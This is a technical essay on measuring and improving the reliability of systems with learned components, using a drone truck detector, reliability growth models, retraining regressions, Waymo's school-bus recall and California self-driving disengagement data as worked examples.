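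Separate estimates are harder to produce for a learned component because a mission profile describes terrain and tasks, not how closely a scene resembles the training data. The Department of Defense partly addresses this by requiring an independent test set that the developers don't see and that includes examples unlike the training data. The requirement doesn't specify the share of unfamiliar examples, so testers could change the detector's average score by changing the mix. They therefore need to report results for familiar and unfamiliar examples separately.

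### Failures of unequal importance

The truck's scoring categories give more weight to a failure that ends a mission than to a broken mirror. A detector's errors need similar severity categories, because missing the only missile launcher in the area could lead to deaths, while missing one truck in a convoy of forty may make no difference.

Suppose 4 of the detector's 204 misses were missile launchers and the rest were supply trucks. A new version, tested on the same flights, misses 8 launchers and 100 supply trucks. Its mean time between misses rises from 2.9 to 5.6 hours, but its mean time between missed launchers falls from 150 to 75 hours. The Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate the consequences of an AI-enabled system's errors, and counting errors separately by severity would include that evaluation in the reliability figures.

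The definition also has to cover cases that the system refers to a person. Pan and colleagues propose counting a referral as a success when a generative system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. That is sensible for an occasional difficult case, but a drone that sent every picture to an analyst would never fail under this rule. The scoring criteria therefore need to limit referrals or count them separately.

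### Errors that nobody logs

Testers on a range know where they parked the trucks, so they can count every miss. In the field, the crew may never learn that the drone missed a truck. If the crew discovers only one miss in ten, it will record about 20 of the 204 misses, and the apparent mean time between misses will be about 30 hours instead of 3.

False alarms are easier to notice than misses, because the operator can look at the box and see no truck in it. Developers who rely on field reports may therefore make the detector worse. Suppose it produces 300 false alarms and 204 misses over 600 hours. The developers then raise the score a box needs before the drone reports it. Over the next 600 hours, false alarms fall to 150, but misses rise to 400. If crews record every false alarm but only a tenth of the misses, the number of recorded errors falls from about 320 to 190, while the actual number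 rises from 504 to 550.

The Department of Defense wants testers to document unexpected outcomes and to assess whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. This will catch many false alarms, but a user who sees only the detector's reports can't recognize a truck it missed. A better check is to have analysts watch a random sample of the recorded video, including stretches where the detector reported nothing. If they check a tenth of those stretches and find 12 missed trucks, the detector probably missed about 120 in all. The estimate is too low if the analysts also overlook camouflaged trucks.

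### Errors shared by every copy

Engineers often improve reliability by adding a second copy of a part. If a radio has a 5 percent chance of failing on a flight and failures are independent, two radios both fail on only 0.25 percent of flights. The same calculation for two drones that each miss 8.5 percent of trucks would suggest that both miss the same truck only 0.7 percent of the time.

However, the drones carry the same detector and look at the same truck in the same surroundings. The detector misses 5 percent of trucks in the desert, where nine in ten trucks are, and 40 percent in the snowy forest, where the rest are. Even if the two drones' errors are independent within each kind of terrain, both will miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.40², or 1.8 percent of trucks, which is two and a half times the simple estimate. If they also see the truck from the same angle, they may make nearly all the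 same errors, in which case the second drone adds almost nothing. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong answer.

Copies of a trained network are identical, so if the enemy starts using a new kind of netting, every drone in a fleet that runs the network can become less reliable as soon as it encounters the netting. The average number of failures over a year might be the same as for independent errors, but they would be concentrated in a few weeks. Hardware can also have shared causes of failure, such as a bad batch of steel, but trucks differ in age, wear and manufacture, so brackets made from that steel won't all crack on the same day.

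Testing a drone's detector on more scenes is more useful than testing more copies of it. Ten drones provide more information than one about differences in cameras and engines, but no more about the detector if all ten fly over the same trucks from the same angles.

### MTBF depends on conditions for hardware too

Defenders of MTBF can reply that most of these problems also apply to machines. A truck lasts longer on roads than on sand, and a radar's failure rate depends on the weather and on which incidents the scorers exclude. The National Research Council states that no system has a single true MTBF, because reliability depends on conditions, stresses, how people use the system and how each copy was made. It recommends treating an estimate from one test as valid only for that test's conditions, unless analysts extrapolate with statistical methods.

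The reply is right that a learned component can have a meaningful failure rate. The detector's result might read: "The detector missed 8.5 percent of trucks in 2,400 encounters at known positions, with 90 percent of encounters in desert and 10 percent in snowy forest. A miss means the drone gave no report within ten seconds." If the result also included the detector's version and the miss rate for each terrain, another team could repeat the test or recalculate the result for a different mix of terrain. The version matters because retraining can make old results invalid. When testers reuse data from earlier tests, the Department of Defense requires a review of any data that later hardware or software changes may have affected.

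An MTBF is enough to describe a learned component's reliability when the weights are fixed, conditions are stable, testers can recognize failures and the component handles a steady number of demands per hour. Suppose a learned component at a repair depot checks photographs of rotor blades for cracks. The camera and lighting never change, 50 blades come through every hour and the component misjudges 1 percent of them. An MTBF of two hours describes its reliability well, provided that inspectors recheck a random sample to find the errors.

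The drone meets few of these conditions. Engineers who have tested a radar at temperatures of 0 and 40 degrees can often make a reasonable estimate for 20 degrees, because temperature is a measurable scale. Viewing angle is a similar scale for a detector, but no such scale connects bare trucks to trucks covered with netting or cut branches. The enemy may also change the mix of conditions after the test.

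Even a comparison between two versions can depend on the mix of terrain. In the earlier example, retraining with snow pictures halved the detector's miss rate over the forest but raised it from 5 to 8 percent over the desert. The retrained version has the lower overall miss rate only if more than about 13 percent of the trucks are in the forest. A program manager can't tell from the two overall miss rates alone which detector to send on a winter deployment.

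## Fix effectiveness and retraining as a fix

A detector that improves over snow but gets worse over desert after retraining is hard to fit into a reliability growth program, because growth models count the failures a fix removes and normally assume it adds none. Models that track individual failure modes represent individual fixes, which the power-law curve does not, so they show what retraining would have to achieve to count as a fix.

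### What a growth model credits to a fix

These models sort failure modes into two types. Managers leave A-modes alone, and engineers correct B-modes, either during a test or after it.

A correction rarely removes a failure mode completely. The fix effectiveness factor, d, is the fraction of the mode's failure rate that the correction removes. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended*, a reference page for users of reliability growth software, gives the example of a mode that causes a failure every 100 hours. After a fix with d = 0.7, it causes one about every 333 hours. With d = 0.9, the interval would be 1,000 hours.

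Fixes also can't affect B-modes that testers haven't seen yet. Let λ_A be the combined rate of the A-modes, λ_B the combined rate of the B-modes, and h the part of λ_B that comes from modes still to appear. After the fixes, the failure intensity is

ρ = λ_A + λ_B − d·(λ_B − h)

Suppose a radar fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of testing, for an MTBF of 50 hours. One failure comes from an A-mode and 19 come from B-modes. New modes are still appearing, and analysts estimate that unseen B-modes account for half of the B-mode failure rate. Fixes with an average d of 0.7 would lower the failure intensity from 0.020 to about 0.013 failures per hour, for a projected MTBF of 75 hours.

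If testing went on until every B-mode had appeared and engineers had fixed it, h would be zero. The share of the initial failure rate that managers choose to address is called the management strategy, MS, so λ_B is MS times the initial rate. Substituting this into the formula and taking the reciprocal gives the highest MTBF the program can reach, its growth potential:

growth potential = initial MTBF / (1 − MS × d)

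The Department of Defense's handbook on reliability growth defines the fix effectiveness factor (d), management strategy (MS) and growth potential. For the radar, MS is 0.95, so with d = 0.7 the growth potential, or ceiling, is 50/(1 − 0.665), or about 149 hours. With d = 0.3 it is about 70 hours. Managers can raise the ceiling only by addressing more of the failure rate or making better fixes, not by testing longer.

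Both figures assume that the fixes cause no new failures. If fixes with d = 0.7 also add 0.004 failures an hour, the lowest achievable intensity rises from 0.0067 to 0.0107, and the ceiling drops from 149 to about 93 hours. ReliaWiki cautions that the effectiveness factor doesn't account for failure modes that corrective actions create.

### The Army's planning curve

PM2 (Planning Model Based on Projection Methodology) uses this arithmetic to produce a curve of MTBF against test time. Its inputs include the management strategy, the average fix effectiveness factor and the average delay before a fix goes in. The National Research Council prefers these inputs to those of the power law because managers can influence them directly.

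The model also needs to describe how quickly testers uncover B-modes. It assumes that there are very many of them and that their rates follow a gamma distribution, in which a few modes fail often and a great many fail rarely. Under those assumptions the rate from unseen modes declines as

h(t) = λ_B / (1 + ct)

where c sets the pace of discovery. For the radar, c is 0.001 per hour if testers uncover half of the B-mode rate in 1,000 hours. The table applies the formula for ρ at different times. In the last column, the added failures build up in step with the fixes.

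| Test hours | MTBF, d = 0.7 | MTBF, d = 0.3 | MTBF, d = 0.7 and fixes add failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 58 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 62 | 72 |
| 4,000 | 107 | 65 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 67 | 87 |
| Ceiling | 149 | 70 | 93 |

This smooth curve assumes that engineers fix every B-mode as soon as it appears. In practice, they usually fix them in batches between test phases, so planners convert the curve into steps, one per phase. Planners also allow for a lag, because a failure in the last days of a phase leaves no time for diagnosis and redesign before the next batch of fixes goes in.

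A program with a target of 90 hours could plan on 2,000 hours of testing if it expected d = 0.7. If its fixes turned out to have d = 0.3, it would never reach the target. If they had d = 0.7 but also added failures, the ceiling would be barely above the target, and the radar would still fall short of the target after 10,000 hours. ReliaWiki suggests a ceiling, or growth potential, about 30 percent above the requirement, and notes that progress gets much harder beyond about two-thirds of the ceiling.

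### Where the effectiveness factors come from

The models treat the fix effectiveness factor, d, as a known number. According to the National Research Council, d comes from subject-matter experts or historical data. ReliaWiki puts the average at about 0.7 and recommends starting with that value, or with 0.4 or less to be cautious. It also recommends testing a fix before assigning it a factor.

For the radar, the projected MTBF after the first 1,000 hours of testing is 75 hours if an expert assigns a fix effectiveness factor of 0.7, but 58 hours if the expert assigns 0.3 to the same failures. Er found that the combat system's projection was also sensitive to this choice and advised assigning conservative factors.

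An expert judging a redesigned bracket can draw on decades of experience with metal fatigue, but there is much less evidence for judging a retrained detector. The experiments described earlier give widely different values for fix effectiveness. When Stein and colleagues added artificial camouflage to their training photographs, they closed 44 percent of the gap between the detector's scores on bare and camouflaged vehicles, and 62 percent of the gap for foliage. Those scores are average precision, not failure rates, so the percentages are only loosely comparable to d. Shaya's removal of the background from radar pictures eliminated about 10 percent of the errors on new scenes. The usual value of 0.7 would have been too optimistic for either change, and about seven times too high for Shaya's.

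### Ways to correct a detector

Suppose that the drone's detector keeps reporting boulders as trucks. Its developers have several ways to correct this.

Developers can add pictures of boulders to the original 50,000 photographs and train a new network from random weights. Training can then balance the new pictures against the old ones, but this option takes the most computing time. It also changes the network's behavior where nothing needed to change, because two networks trained on identical photographs from different random weights will make some different mistakes.

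Fine-tuning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The developers keep the current weights and continue training on a smaller set of pictures, mostly of boulders. The new detector starts out close to the old one, but if the set contains few trucks, nothing in the training stops it from getting worse at finding them.

A third approach is to calculate a change to the weights directly. In neural network repair, engineers list inputs the network gets wrong and inputs it must keep getting right, and a program searches for a small change that corrects the outputs for the first list and keeps them correct for the second.

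The developers can also leave the network unchanged and add an ordinary rule to filter its output. For example, the drone could discard any detection at the mapped position of a known boulder. An engineer can read the rule and tell exactly when it applies. But the rule would also discard the detection of a truck parked beside the boulder, and it wouldn't help with boulders that aren't on the map.

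### How a correction reaches other inputs

Each method except the outside rule changes weights that the detector uses for every input. The two-weight detector from earlier shows how the effects spread. It scores each patch of a picture as s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 4, where x₁ is the patch's outline value and x₂ is its shadow value. Training set w₁ to 1.6 and w₂ to 3.2.

When a training step corrects the detector on one input, a, each weight moves in proportion to the measurement it multiplies. The step therefore changes s for some other input, b, by

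η · (label of a − score of a) · (x₁ᵃx₁ᵇ + x₂ᵃx₂ᵇ)

The last bracket measures how much the two inputs have in common. A boulder in the sun has an outline value of 0 and a shadow value of 2, and a truck in the sun has values of 1 and 2. The bracket is 4 both for the boulder with itself and for the boulder with the truck, so every step that lowers s for the boulder lowers it by the same amount for the truck. A truck under cloud has no shadow, so its bracket with the boulder is 0 and training on boulders doesn't change its s.

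In a large network, the same formula holds approximately for small steps if we replace the measurements with how strongly each weight influences the output. Two pictures that look unrelated to a person can overlap in this sense, and engineers can't easily tell by looking which ones do.

The table shows the scores after three corrections. It includes a truck half hidden behind a tree, with an outline value of 0.4 and a full shadow.

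| Patch | Original weights (1.6, 3.2) | Trained further on boulders only (1.6, 0) | Boulders and sunny trucks (8, 0) | Half-hidden trucks as well (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder in sun | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Truck in sun | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Truck under cloud | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Half-hidden truck in sun | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Training on boulders alone eliminates the false alarm, but the detector then misses the trucks. Adding pictures of sunny trucks produces much better weights. With these, the detector finds even the truck under cloud, although the developers added no picture of one. But it misses the half-hidden truck, which the old detector found by its shadow. That truck's score falls from 0.95 to 0.31, below the drone's threshold of 0.5. The weights in the last column classify all four patches correctly, so this loss was avoidable. It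 happened because the developers' training pictures included no half-hidden trucks.

Neural network repair has the same limit. To leave the score of a sunny truck unchanged, a repair program must raise w₁ by 2 for every 1 it subtracts from w₂. By the time the boulder's score reaches 0.02, the weights are 8 and 0, and the model no longer detects the half-hidden truck. With only two weights, protecting a different patch as well would make any change impossible. A network with millions of weights allows far more changes, but the program can protect only the inputs or conditions that engineers specify.

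### Counting what an update breaks

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call an input a negative flip if the old version of a model got it right and the new version gets it wrong. An example is a half-hidden truck that only the old version recognizes. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in the total number of errors equals the number of negative flips minus the number of positive flips.

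The total can therefore hide a lot of change. Suppose the old detector misses 204 of 2,400 trucks and the new one misses 180. The new detector may find 24 trucks that the old one missed and still find all the others, or it may find 100 that the old one missed and miss 76 that the old one found. An operator who has learned where to trust the old detector would notice the difference, and so would an engineer checking whether the last fix worked as intended.

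Negative flips also make the fix effectiveness factor ambiguous. In the earlier example of retraining with snow pictures, if 2,160 of the 2,400 trucks are in the desert and 240 are in the forest, misses in the forest fall from 96 to 48, but misses in the desert rise from 108 to about 173. A program that treats snow as a failure mode would record a factor of 0.5. If it also counts the extra desert misses against the fix, the factor is about −0.18, which is outside the range of 0 to 1 that ReliaWiki's model accepts.

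In the experiments on military images described earlier, such losses appeared after some changes in training but not others. The scores cover whole groups of pictures, so they show only the balance of positive and negative flips. A group's score may hold steady even when the new version gets many of its pictures wrong for the first time.

### Reducing regressions, and the price

The simplest precaution is to keep the old training pictures and mix them with the new ones, as in the third and fourth columns of scores for the two-weight detector. This requires storage and longer training, and both grow with every update.

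Yan and colleagues instead penalize the new network during training for departing from the old one's outputs, and give more weight to inputs that the old one got right. They call this focal distillation. A stronger penalty prevents more negative flips but leaves less room to improve, so developers have to choose how strong to make it. The penalty can also preserve the old network's faults. The old two-weight detector found trucks largely by their shadows, and a penalty that keeps those scores in place makes it harder to stop the detector from reporting boulders.

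Yan and colleagues found that using a group of networks as the reference could reduce negative flips further. Averaging the outputs of several networks evens out random differences between training runs. But if all of them have to run during use, five networks need about five times as much computing as one, which is a serious problem on a small drone.

Developers can also keep both versions. If the drone used the old detector over the desert and the retrained one over the forest, it would miss 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 6.5 percent of trucks. The old version alone misses 8.5 percent and the new one 9.2 percent. Using both requires a way to identify the terrain below the drone, and the developers now have two networks to test and maintain.

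### Waymo and the school buses

A Waymo case shows how hard it can be to judge a fix from outside the company that made it. In September 2025, a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stopped in Atlanta for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and past its left side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

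Waymo traced the behavior to a software update. According to the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the older features then made the car drive on.

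Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm rather than move out of its path. Waymo attributed 12 citations dated between September 25 and November 14 to the behavior, and reported no collisions.

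The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, kept its own count of incidents involving Waymo cars. In late November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's lawyer said five of them happened after November 5, when the correction had only begun to reach the cars (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani 2026), or 23 according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad 2026).

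| Period | State of the software | Violations documented in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to November 5, 2025 | August release on most cars from mid-September | 14 |
| November 5 to late November | Correction reaching cars, complete by November 17 | 5 |
| Late November to mid-January 2026 | Correction on all affected cars | 4 or 5 |

These counts can't be turned into a fix effectiveness factor because the periods differ in length and the last one includes the winter holidays, when school buses don't run. The right measure of exposure would be the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle in a letter that December (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for the failure modes and mechanisms, and for every related design change since March 2020, with the software versions before and after.

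Failure modes matter here because the same violation can have different causes. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, but the board has not yet determined the probable cause. If the wrong answer was the main cause, the incident counts against Waymo's school-bus record but provides little evidence about whether the November correction worked on the failure mode it was meant to fix.

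In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Knowing that most of the incidents came after the correction isn't enough to judge how well it worked, because that share also depends on how long each period was. Suppose that the incidents NHTSA counted come from nine weeks of school before the correction was complete and 35 weeks after it, with the same number of bus encounters each week. If the correction had done nothing, 80 percent of the incidents would have come after it. If it had cut the incident rate by 70 percent, 54 percent still would have. A majority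 is therefore consistent with a fix that did nothing and with one as effective as the average that reliability engineers assume. The correction did not end the violations, though, and NHTSA will investigate what caused the later ones.

The regulators' documents don't attribute the behavior to a learned component. Waymo left the cause field blank in the recall report. It described the defect as involving a changed prediction method without specifying whether it was a neural network, and the remedy as a software update without specifying whether anyone retrained anything. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met with the district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Collecting such data would be a natural step toward retraining a system that recognizes bus lights, but the data would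 be just as useful for testing one.

The case is still a clear example of a regression. The features that moved the cars along had been harmless until an update to another part of the software changed what they responded to, even though the code for those features stayed the same.

### Ordinary software breaks too

Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the faulty predictions came from a trained network, so the same thing could have happened with conventional code. Defenders of growth models can fairly point out that programmers also introduce faults when they correct old ones, and that a change to a program can have effects far from where it was made, through shared data, memory and timing. Software teams deal with this through regression tests, in which they store inputs that earlier versions handled correctly and rerun them on every new version.

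Regression tests also work on neural networks. If retraining makes a detector miss 3 percent of the desert trucks it used to find, a stored set of 100 such trucks has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the detector now misses. If the detector now misses 1 in 1,000, a set of 1,000 has only a 63 percent chance of including one. A stored set can't reveal a loss on half-hidden trucks unless it contains some.

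That last weakness applies to code too, but programmers can partly remedy it by seeing which lines changed and which other parts of the program depend on them, and writing new tests for those parts. Retraining may change every weight, so developers have much less information about which inputs are at risk.

Whether this is a difference of degree depends on how much each update adds to the failure rate compared with how much it removes. Suppose that every retraining adds 0.0003 failures an hour through negative flips, and that the fix has d = 0.7. Correcting a mode with a rate of 0.002 removes 0.0014 failures an hour, so the update is well worth making. Correcting a mode with a rate of 0.0004 removes only 0.00028, so the detector gets slightly worse. Reliability growth stops once the remaining modes all have rates below 0.0003/0.7, or about 0.0004 failures an hour, unless developers can correct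 several modes in one retraining without adding more negative flips.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, with a smaller number in place of 0.0003. If the added rate for learned components is somewhat larger but shrinks as the component matures, engineers can keep using the same models by lowering d or by adding a term for new failures, as in the radar example.

To find out, developers would need to track many updates to both kinds of component, ideally within one product. For each update they would record the failures it removed, the failures it added, and how many of the added failures their regression tests caught before release. They would also need fresh test inputs each time, because developers usually adjust a new version until it passes the stored tests. Those tests will therefore tend to show few negative flips, however many occur in use.

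## Growth models fitted to data from AI systems

Developers rarely publish which failures each update removed or added. The main public record comes from California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report how often a human takes over. Researchers have fitted growth models to these reports since 2018. Others have applied similar models to an image classifier, the perception software of a simulated car, and AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

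### Disengagements as failures

California's testing program, which began in 2014, lets companies run self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver behind the wheel. A disengagement happens when the car leaves autonomous mode and the human starts driving, because the software asked for help or the driver thought it unsafe to continue. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents in the program's reports for 2014 to 2017, which covered 144 cars and about 1.1 million miles. There were about 127 disengagements for every accident, enough to fit a curve to disengagements, though accidents are mostly too few for that.

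Before December 2017, the reports gave only monthly totals. Later reports give each disengagement's date, location and cause, along with the car's identification number. They still give each car's mileage only by month, so nobody outside the company knows how far the fleet had driven when a particular disengagement occurred. Growth models require that figure, so each study below had to work around its absence.

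### Fitting the curves

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used the reports of Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles in California and Cruise about 141,000, while no other company had reached 10,000. Merkel plotted cumulative disengagements against cumulative distance, with one point per month, and fitted two curves. One was the Musa-Okumoto model, in which the failure rate falls by a constant proportion with each failure. The other was the Gompertz model,

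N(t) = a·k^(b^t)

where a is the number of failures that testers will eventually find, and b and k are constants between 0 and 1. This curve can start slowly, steepen and then level off, which suits a project whose testers get better at finding faults.

The Musa-Okumoto curve fitted better than the Gompertz curve. Its typical error was about 2.5 disengagements for each company, compared with 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise under Gompertz. However, cumulative counts make almost any smooth curve appear to fit well. Each point includes all the earlier events, so the total can only rise, and a bad month appears as a slight bend. The least-squares method that Merkel used also assumes that the points' errors are independent, which they can't be when the points share most of their events.

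In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analyzed 479 dated disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 |
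| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |

In their model, the expected number of disengagements for a car on day t is λ₀(t)·x(t), where λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles and x(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles. They estimated daily distance by dividing each month's miles evenly among its days. Miles therefore measure exposure, but reliability improves with calendar time, whereas in the Crow-AMSAA model it improves only as testing accumulates. Using calendar time makes sense for these companies because they also test in other states and in simulation, and fixes from any of this testing can reach the cars in California.

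Hong and colleagues tried three formulas for λ₀(t): Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and a Weibull curve, which also levels off at a fixed total. They compared these with a spline, a flexible curve built from smooth pieces that can follow ups and downs the formulas can't. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower values are better. The AIC falls as a model makes the data more probable and rises by 2 for each parameter estimated.

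| Company | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,769.8 | 2,769.7 | 2,770.6 | 2,756.2 |
| Cruise | 2,051.3 | 2,047.4 | 2,048.3 | 2,046.1 |
| Pony AI | 499.8 | 504.6 | 498.7 | 479.7 |
| Zoox | 687.7 | 689.6 | 689.4 | 688.8 |

Scores can be compared only between models for the same company. For Waymo, the three formulas score almost the same, so we can't tell from 224 disengagements which of them is right. The spline scores better than they do by more than 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, which suggests that the disengagement rate changed in ways no steady growth curve describes. For Zoox, the best model was Musa-Okumoto with its growth parameter at zero, which is a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles.

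In the best-fitting formulas, Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but its early figures are weak evidence because all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengagement than others, after adjusting for mileage. They found no sign of it at any of the four companies. That is plausible for cars that run the same software.

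### Overdispersion and Waymo's missing trend

The growth in Waymo's fitted curve may be due to chance. Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model, in which a company's expected disengagements in month t are

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of disengagements per mile. A negative β means reliability is growing.

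The estimate of β has a margin of error, and its size depends on how much monthly counts vary by chance. In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about 9 disengagements a month, so chance alone should move the monthly count up or down by about 3, the square root of 9. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed. To measure overdispersion, analysts calculate

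φ = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected, divided by the degrees of freedom

where the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of values the model had to estimate. If the counts follow a Poisson process, φ is close to 1. For Waymo, it was 2.03, so the typical monthly swing was about 4 instead of 3.

Disengagements can cluster. A new software version may handle one junction badly, so every car that passes through it that month may disengage there. A company may also move its fleet to harder streets for a few weeks. Ten disengagements at one junction carry much less information than ten unrelated ones, but the Poisson formula gives them equal weight, so its margin of error is too narrow. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of φ. For Waymo, this raised the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016.

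| Company | β | φ | Corrected standard error | 95% range for the monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −5% to +1% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | −4% to +5% |

Without the correction, Waymo's slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero. If the rate were not changing, a slope at least that far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, which makes the result borderline. With the correction, the slope is 1.3 standard errors below zero and the probability rises to 19 percent, which is unconvincing evidence of a trend. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report progress.

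That is sound advice, but Waymo's cars may still have been improving. Compounded over the two years, the range for Waymo runs from a 70 percent fall in the disengagement rate to a 27 percent rise, and the halving in the earlier analysis is well within it. Cruise and Pony AI still show reliability growth after the correction, although the same doubt about the two early cars applies to Pony AI's slope.

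The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't identify the cause of the extra variation. If the cause was a change of route halfway through the study, the slope could be wrong, and a larger standard error wouldn't correct it. The Crow-AMSAA confidence intervals for the generator depend on the same Poisson assumption, so they would also be too narrow if the test data were overdispersed.

### Forecasting later disengagements

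Hong and colleagues compared their curves only with the data used to fit them. Two other studies made forecasts from early data and compared them with later data.

Merkel fitted the Musa-Okumoto model to the first two-thirds of each company's months and compared its forecasts with the later counts. The two were broadly consistent, though Waymo had more disengagements than predicted and Cruise had fewer. The confidence bands were wide, especially for Cruise. The Gompertz model failed because the fitting program couldn't find plausible parameter values from the shorter record.

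Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, made many short forecasts instead of one long one. They fitted eight growth models, including Duane's, Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto, to 528 Waymo disengagements from 51 months of testing. As the record lengthened, they repeatedly used each model to predict the number of miles to the next disengagement, then checked whether the predicted probabilities were right. For example, if a model often gives a 30 percent chance that the next disengagement will come within 2,000 miles, that should happen in about 30 percent of those cases.

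Most of the models failed this check. Some were consistently too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto came closest. Goel-Okumoto, which assumes a finite number of faults, was too optimistic. The researchers then recalibrated the models by using their past errors to adjust later predictions. For example, if events that a model gave a 30 percent chance had happened half the time, its next prediction of 30 percent would be raised to about 50 percent. Recalibration removed much of the bias, and four of the five models shown, including Duane's, then gave similar estimates of 7,000 to 8,000 miles for the median distance to the next disengagement.

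Zhao and colleagues' study of Waymo disengagements is the best evidence so far that a growth model can be useful for a system with learned components, but it relies on partly simulated data. Waymo's early reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random positions within each month. With about ten disengagements a month, many of the gaps that the models had to predict were simulated from a Poisson process, which the models also assume. The researchers repeated the analysis with different random positions to see how much the results depended on them, but this can't restore clusters lost in the monthly totals.

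Zhao and colleagues also state that a growth model's good forecasting record is little evidence of how reliable the newest software is, because the model extends the trend from earlier versions. If the latest update makes the car much worse, the forecast does not change until the next disengagement. They therefore recommend growth models for planning tests but rule them out for deciding whether a safety-critical system meets a very low failure rate.

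Waymo's later record shows how a longer forecast can go wrong. Caleb King, a software developer at JMP who worked on the four-company study, later gave a talk on Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2021. He found long periods of improvement, interrupted in 2016 and 2018. By 2020 the fleet had about six or seven disengagements a month, but around the end of that year the number began to rise, eventually reaching almost 30 a month.

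The Gompertz curve for Waymo from the four-company study, extended to the middle of 2021, gives about 0.018 disengagements per thousand miles. To have 30 disengagements a month at that rate, Waymo's fleet would have had to drive about 1.7 million miles a month in California, 15 times its average during the study. Hong and colleagues never proposed extending the curve that far, and the comparison is rough because King identified the phases by eye and measured the calendar time between disengagements. He did plot disengagements against miles and found no strong relationship. A forecast from the 2019 curve would have failed, though the cause may have been that the cars became worse or that Waymo started testing them somewhere harder.

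### What a disengagement misses

A disengagement rate can also fall because the drivers have changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 extension of the work on Waymo's disengagements, distinguishes passive disengagements, which the car's systems initiate, from active ones, which depend on the safety driver. It concludes that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator.

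Zhao and colleagues warn that disengagements can fall while more dangerous situations go unhandled, because better software can weaken a safety driver's readiness to intervene. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, and its safety driver takes over in 90. A new software version cuts the number of dangerous situations to 60, but the driver now trusts the car, pays less attention, and takes over in only 40. Disengagements have fallen from 90 to 40, but unhandled dangerous situations have doubled from 10 to 20.

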